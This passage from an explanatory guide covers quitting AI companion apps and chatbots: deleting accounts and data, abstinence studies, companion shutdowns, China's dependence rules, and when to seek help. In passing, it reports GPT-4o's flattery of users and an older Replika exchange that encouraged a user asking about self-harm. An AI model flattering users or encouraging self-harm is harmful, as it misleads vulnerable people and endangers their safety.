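| Time on all chatbots | Down by more than half | The companion is down, but another chatbot has taken up the time |
| Extensions | One or two a week | Most nights |
| Sleep | Close to seven hours | No change, or worse |
| Other people | Football most weeks, and both calls | The same evenings alone, with television |
| Messages to his ex-wife | He writes most of them without help | He puts off replying |
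| How he feels at 9.30 | Briefly annoyed | Restless until 7 the next evening |

Each kind of failure needs a different change. If he extends the limit most nights, he could try a longer wait or move the chat to before dinner. If he keeps to 45 minutes but spends the evenings alone, the limit is working, but he needs to replace the chats with something other than football. If he sleeps worse or his mood drops sharply, he should relax the limit and see a doctor, because the chats may have been masking a depression that needs treatment.

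If the plan succeeds, he should be slow to drop it. In the phone experiment, most of the paid group's reduction disappeared within weeks of the last payment. He could keep the hours and the kitchen charger, which take little effort, and see whether he still needs the 45-minute cap. If he has set the limit three times and overridden it each time, a smaller allowance is unlikely to work, and he may find it easier to keep the app off his phone.

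## Deleting an application, and losing one

Suppose the delivery driver overrides his 45-minute limit every night and decides to get rid of the companion app. He deletes it from his phone, but the company still has his chats and character, and if he has a subscription, it will probably charge him again next month.

### Four separate acts

Leaving an AI service can mean removing the app, cancelling the subscription, erasing the stored conversations or deleting the account. Doing one doesn't necessarily do the others.

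| Act | What it stops | What it can leave behind |
|---|---|---|
| Removing the app | Notifications and quick access on that device | The subscription, the account and every chat |
| Cancelling the subscription | Future payments | A free account with all its chats |
| Erasing conversations | The company's storage of those chats, usually within 30 days | The account, and files saved separately |
| Deleting the account | Access to the account and its contents | Payments through an app store |

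Users can easily overlook a subscription when they delete an app or account. Deleting a ChatGPT account cancels a subscription that OpenAI bills directly but not one bought through Apple, according to OpenAI's *Deleting your ChatGPT account*. Neither removing the Replika app nor deleting the account cancels the subscription, according to Replika's *Why did I get billed after deleting my account*. A user who deletes her companion in March could therefore still be paying for it in June. Replika advises people to cancel on the platform where they subscribed and check there that the cancellation worked.

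A deleted chat disappears from the user's history at once, but OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* and Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* both say the company may take up to 30 days to delete it from its own systems. OpenAI can keep a chat for longer for legal or security reasons, or if it has already removed the link between the chat and the user. In 2025, a US court hearing the New York Times's copyright case ordered OpenAI to keep chats that users had deleted. That obligation ended in September of the same year. OpenAI told users that the order didn't affect their choice about whether it could train on their chats. Anthropic has separate terms for chats that users let it train on. With any company, deleting a chat doesn't remove what a model has already learned from it.

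Deleting a ChatGPT conversation also leaves behind any file the user saved separately. Someone who uploaded a medical letter may need to delete it from the file library as well.

People who want a copy of their chats are safer downloading it before they delete their account. A ChatGPT export can take up to seven days to arrive, and the download link for one requested in settings expires after 24 hours, according to OpenAI's *Exporting your ChatGPT history and data*. Claude's link also expires after 24 hours, and users have to request the export on the web or in the desktop app, according to Anthropic's *How can I export my Claude data*. Both companies' links work only when the user is signed in to the same account, so someone who requests a copy and deletes the account that evening may never receive it. Anthropic also warns that deleting a Claude account removes the user's projects and any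 unused credits. Deleting a Replika account permanently removes the companion's profile, chat history and photos, according to Replika's *How do I delete my account*. In the EU and Britain, users have a legal right to ask a company for a copy of their personal data before deleting an account.

Deleting the account has a clear advantage over just removing the app, because chats in a forgotten account can pass to a new owner if the company is sold, as Character.AI's users discovered. The caterer with a personal agent also needs to withdraw the agent's permissions in her email, calendar and bank settings.

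But deleting an account does little to prevent further use. OpenAI lets people use ChatGPT without signing in, and someone who has deleted an account can open another with the same email address after 30 days. The employee who can't finish a difficult email could be using ChatGPT again within a minute. A Replika user who returns has to start again with a new character, which is a stronger deterrent but also a greater loss.

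### What trials of stopping have found

Most chatbot experiments have started people on AI rather than taking it away. *A two-week break from ChatGPT reduces loneliness and boosts in-person socializing* (Dolan, 2026) quotes Dora Zhao, who led the American trial of a break from AI, giving this as one reason for the trial. Most people in that trial used ChatGPT for work, so their slight fall in loneliness is weak evidence of how people feel after giving up an AI companion.

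Of those in the two-week group who finished the trial, 81% had no known lapse during the break, according to Zhao and colleagues. The figure is 70% if everyone who dropped out is counted as having lapsed. Two weeks after the break, the two-week group reported using AI less than the one-day group did, but account records shared by some participants showed no clear difference. The two-week group also felt more competent and more in control of their choices than the one-day group, by 0.18 SD on each measure. Neither of these differences was clear at the end of the break, so it would help if another trial found them too.

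*Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) is a much smaller study that gives a better idea of what days without AI are like. It asked 11 heavy users in South Korea to work without language models for four days, and analysed the diaries and interviews of the 10 who did. Participants found the days frustrating. They put off tasks, underestimated how long work would take and accepted a lower standard of writing. Some avoided asking colleagues for help because they didn't want to seem lazy, though two who did ask found people more helpful than the AI.

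They also understood their work better, because they had to work out the reasoning themselves, and felt the results were more their own. One of them, a junior developer, had come to see himself as "a developer who can't even catch a bug". A student said she wouldn't have taken part if she had had a coding assignment that week, so four days that participants chose may understate how hard it would be to stop permanently. The study had no comparison group, and nine of the ten participants were in their twenties.

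The University of Calgary's *How AI Chatbots Affect Cognition, Behavior, and Physiology across Access/Abstinence Phases* could show how much a small obstacle to using chatbots helps. Participants go through four phases in about two weeks: normal use, a block they can bypass, a full block, and normal use again. Researchers measure their brain activity, heart activity, breathing and pupil size, and give them thinking tasks. The study lists recruitment as closed but gives no results. If everyone goes through the phases in the same order, the effect of the full block may be hard to separate from the effect of practice at living without AI.

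### A week without social media

The nearest comparison for quitting an app that people use for pleasure comes from social media. Wadsley and Ihssen (2023), in *Restricting social networking site use for one week produces varied effects*, asked 51 students at Durham University to stay off social networks for a week. Only seven managed it completely, but average use across the whole group fell from 208 minutes a day to 35. In the days after the week ended, it rose only to 146 minutes.

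Students felt slightly less bored and less negative during the week. Their positive feelings also seemed to dip, but fell clearly only after they were allowed back. Their cravings didn't increase. A third of the students scored high enough on a questionnaire to count as "disordered" users, but students with higher scores did not react worse to the week. These results are uncertain because the study had no control group and only 35 students answered enough questions about their mood. Coursework or survey fatigue could explain the late fall in positive feelings.

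In *Social Media Is Not Heroin* (Nautilus, 2023), Wadsley argues that heavy social media use is better described as a habit than an addiction, since giving up an addiction for a week should substantially change mood and motivation. That is a fair reading for these students, none of whom had sought clinical help, but it may not apply to companion apps. Someone who deletes a companion app loses the one character he talks to, while a student who leaves Instagram can still message her friends. In the UK trial by Kirk and colleagues, some people felt sad about losing a chatbot they had used for only four weeks.

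The two studies differed strikingly in lapses. Zhao's participants had blocking software and a cash bonus, while the Durham students kept the apps on their phones and were only advised to limit access. The products and the people differed too, but anyone planning to quit would do well to use blocking software rather than rely on willpower.

### People who try to quit companion apps

Teenagers who write about quitting Character.AI often describe going back. *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (Namvarpour, Brofsky and colleagues, 2025) found that 36 posts, about 11% of its sample, asked for advice on how to quit. One teenager who had deleted the app countless times wrote, "I always end up reinstalling it whenever I'm feeling low."

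Adults report similar trouble. In *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, a 2026 study by Shen, Huang and colleagues, most people tried simply to cut down or stop, with mixed results. One had repeatedly deleted their account and chats but still couldn't stop using ChatGPT. Many found it more helpful to replace the chatbot with something that met the same need. People who had used it for roleplay turned to writing stories, drawing or roleplaying with other people, and one who had talked to fictional characters joined fan communities. For someone who mainly wants company, the researchers suggest that real relationships can fill the same role, but these take longer to arrange than a hobby like drawing.

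Two first-person accounts show how different quitting can feel. In the first, Mark Carrigan, who writes about AI in universities, deleted his ChatGPT and Claude accounts to find out where they were useful and where he used them out of habit. In *One week after deleting my LLM accounts*, he reported that he had let many passing questions drop, including one about the economics of escape rooms. His air filter was still showing a warning light because he hadn't looked up the manual. When a question about his health came up, he realised that he already knew the answer and had been using chatbots for confidence. He felt less distracted, though he was also on holiday from work.

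The second, much sadder account comes from *"Death" of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026). A married father had played a prince on an AI chat app, with a female knight who protected him. He noticed that he was spending more and more time in that world and uninstalled the app. "Now I feel empty," he wrote on Reddit, although he knew the knight was software. His decision still looks sound by the standards of endorsement on reflection.

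Neither account is necessarily typical, since people who leave a chatbot easily, or return to it without regret, seldom post about it.

### When the company ends it

Many users lose an application without choosing to delete it. A company can close the service, remove a feature or replace the model, and any of these changes may leave users feeling that they have lost someone. The table compares six examples.

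| Event | What users lost | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| Replika, February 2023 | Erotic roleplay, and for some users the personality they knew | None; the change was abrupt |
| Soulmate, 2023 | The whole app and its characters | Announced before the closure |
| ChatGPT's move to GPT-5, August 2025 | The warmer manner of the older model | Launch announced ahead of time |
| Retirement of GPT-4o from ChatGPT, February 2026 | The model itself | About two weeks |
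| Qwen, July 2026 | Custom characters | Immediate shutdown |
| Doubao, July 2026 | Custom characters | Three months to move them to another app |

Poonsiriwong and colleagues studied how people on five Reddit forums wrote about such endings, including ones they had chosen. Users who ended the relationship themselves showed more closure. Those who thought a change might be reversible often got stuck trying to repair the companion, and those who saw the companion as most human grieved most intensely. The comparison doesn't show that choosing an ending causes closure, because people who choose to leave may already have become less attached. But choosing plausibly helps, because someone who picks the day can prepare for it.

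A changed companion can also be harder to mourn than a deleted one. The app still opens and the character keeps its name and face, but it talks differently. Psychologists call this kind of loss "ambiguous", a term they also use when a relative has dementia or is missing. After Replika removed erotic roleplay, users described their companions as cold or "lobotomized". When Soulmate closed, users held digital funerals, and Jaime Banks found that they shifted between seeing the closure as software becoming outdated, as a breakup and as a death.

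De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024) found in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* that active Replika users felt closer to their AI companion than to their best human friend, and expected to mourn losing it more than losing any other technology.

*Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) describes a later study in which Julian De Freitas and colleagues analysed 54,861 Reddit posts from the 30 days before and after the Replika and GPT-5 updates. Negative posts rose from 13% to 38% on the Replika forum and from 20% to 33% on the ChatGPT forum. Posts expressing sadness or anger about a loss also rose. Among posts about losing an attachment, about 20% on Replika's forum and 15% on ChatGPT's used terms such as "depressed" or "can't cope".

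These percentages describe posts by people keen enough to use a forum, and the researchers could not diagnose anyone. Users complain after many software updates, so the rise in negative posts alone isn't evidence of grief. Posts in which people called their chatbot "gone" or "someone else" are better evidence. Replika attracts people who want an intimate relationship, which could by itself explain why the ChatGPT reaction was milder, so the difference doesn't show that OpenAI's advance notice helped.

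OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying users within days of the GPT-5 launch, then retired it from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. The company said that only about 0.1% of users still chose it each day, but ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, so that is still a large group. OpenAI had also tried to reduce GPT-4o's flattery in spring 2025, so part of what its admirers missed may have been a fault. Even when a company is right to correct such a fault, it may still owe users some warning.

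In *Unilateral Relationship Revision Power in Human-AI Companion Interaction*, the philosopher Benjamin Lange argues that the moral problem lies in the company's power over the companion. A human friend can change or leave, but no third party decides what the friend is. In Lange's view, the company does have this control over a companion, so the relationship lacks conditions that the ordinary norms of friendship assume. If Lange is right, a user who feels betrayed by the chatbot has a complaint against the company.

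### China's rules on emotional dependence

China's interim measures, which require a reminder of the time, also forbid AI services to "induce emotional dependence or addiction" or to damage users' real relationships, as quoted in TechRadar's *‘Being heard and accepted, even by a machine, can be meaningful’*. On the day the measures took effect in July, ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen dropped their companion features, according to Sixth Tone's *China’s Chatbot Users Are Grieving the Loss of Their AI Partners* (2026). Doubao users had until 15 October to move their characters to Maoxiang, a ByteDance companion app, before permanent deletion.

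The scale of the loss is unclear. Doubao had more than 8 million custom characters in May 2024, but some users had made several, and no later figure is available. By June 2026, the app had grown from 26 million monthly users to 382 million.

One of the people Sixth Tone interviewed, a 24-year-old postgraduate called Li, had talked to a character from a video game for most of two years, sometimes for more than five hours a day. She credited him with pulling her out of self-doubt. She understood why the company had to obey the rules, but not why it ended the feature so bluntly.

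Another user had built a character from her ex-boyfriend's voice recordings and personality, and exchanged more than 35,000 messages with it. By Sixth Tone's account, this had become an addiction that kept her attached to her ex-boyfriend. The rules were meant to protect users like her, but when Doubao dropped the feature, she moved her data to Maoxiang and paid for another copy of him on a third service. Neither felt the same, and she would still happily pay to have the original back.

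Two interviews can't show whether the rules do more good than harm. Other users may be sleeping better, and people who would have become dependent next year won't know that they avoided it. Maoxiang continued, so the rules didn't require every companion service to close. The companies behind Doubao and Qwen chose to withdraw the features, perhaps because that was simpler than showing regulators that the features were safe.

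Chen Yu, a doctoral student at Fudan University who studies AI companionship, wants platforms to let people save memories, move characters and mourn them. Poonsiriwong and colleagues would go further and design the ending from the start. One of their prototypes is a cloud-shaped companion whose limited lifespan users know about from the first day. Such a design could make the loss easier to accept, but a company that earns money from renewals has little reason to build it.

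### Stopping at once or by degrees

No published trial has compared stopping chatbot use suddenly with stopping gradually. The best-known evidence comes from smoking. In *Gradual Versus Abrupt Smoking Cessation* (2016), Nicola Lindson-Hawley and colleagues randomly assigned 697 smokers in England either to stop abruptly on a set day or to cut down over the two weeks before it. Four weeks after that day, 49% of those who stopped abruptly were still not smoking, compared with 39% of those who cut down first. After six months, the figures were 22% and 15.5%.

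This is a reason to seriously consider stopping suddenly, but quitting cigarettes is a poor model for cutting back on a general assistant. The smokers wanted to quit completely, and they had nicotine patches to help. The employee wants to write her own difficult emails but keep the spelling corrections, so she could cut down gradually without ever quitting.

Quitting a companion app all at once gives the user a clear rule, so he doesn't have to decide every evening whether he has had enough. But it also leaves his evenings empty before he has found anything to fill them. If the app has been his only comfort at night, cutting down gradually gives him time to find out which hours are hardest.

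A gradual plan works better with a fixed last day, because cutting down without one can go on for months. The driver, who was spending 150 minutes a day with his companion, could cut down to 90 minutes a day in the first week, 45 in the second, 20 in the third and none in the fourth. He would use the freed time for football and calls to his son from the start. On the last evening he could say goodbye and delete the app.

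He could also keep the account for a fortnight after that and then decide whether to delete it. This protects him from losing something he turns out to value, but it makes going back easier. Someone who has already reinstalled the app five times is probably better off deleting the account as soon as any export has arrived. One lapse doesn't mean he has failed. The Durham students who broke their promise still cut their use a great deal.

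### When to delete, and when to get help

Deletion is a reasonable choice when smaller limits have failed, the person can meet the need another way, and they would still want to delete the app after thinking it over calmly. The woman who cancels plans to stay home with a chatbot has tried to cut down twice, and if she has friends who still invite her out, deleting the app could do her a lot of good. Deletion is also reasonable for someone who doesn't want a company to keep what they confide, even if they use the app for only five minutes a month.

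Deleting an app is a bad choice when it does something necessary that nothing else will do, such as reading medicine labels to a blind man. The housebound woman might be better off with more human company, but deleting her chatbot won't provide it. She could first arrange a weekly call from a befriending service, see whether it suits her, and then decide how much she still wants the app.

In *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots* (2024), Bethanie Maples and colleagues surveyed 1,006 students who used Replika. Thirty of them said, without being asked, that it had halted their suicidal thoughts. These reports can't prove that Replika saved anyone, but they are a good reason not to take a companion away abruptly from someone who is having suicidal thoughts. They don't justify relying on one, though, and Scientific American describes an older exchange in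 which Replika encouraged a user who asked about self-harm. Replika's maker said in 2023 that it had trained its models to respond more safely.

People should see a doctor or therapist if low mood lasts for most of two weeks after they stop using a chatbot, if they can't sleep or work, or if they keep returning to a chatbot they want to leave. They should also get help if a chatbot has led them to believe things that alarm the people who know them. A therapist can treat the depression or compulsive need for reassurance that often makes stopping difficult. Other people may laugh at grief for a chatbot, so it can help to begin with practical facts, such as four hours' sleep and three missed shifts.

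Anyone who is thinking about suicide should contact emergency services or a crisis line immediately. In the United States people can call or text 988, and in Britain and Ireland they can ring Samaritans on 116 123. The decision about the app can wait until they are safe and have somebody with them.
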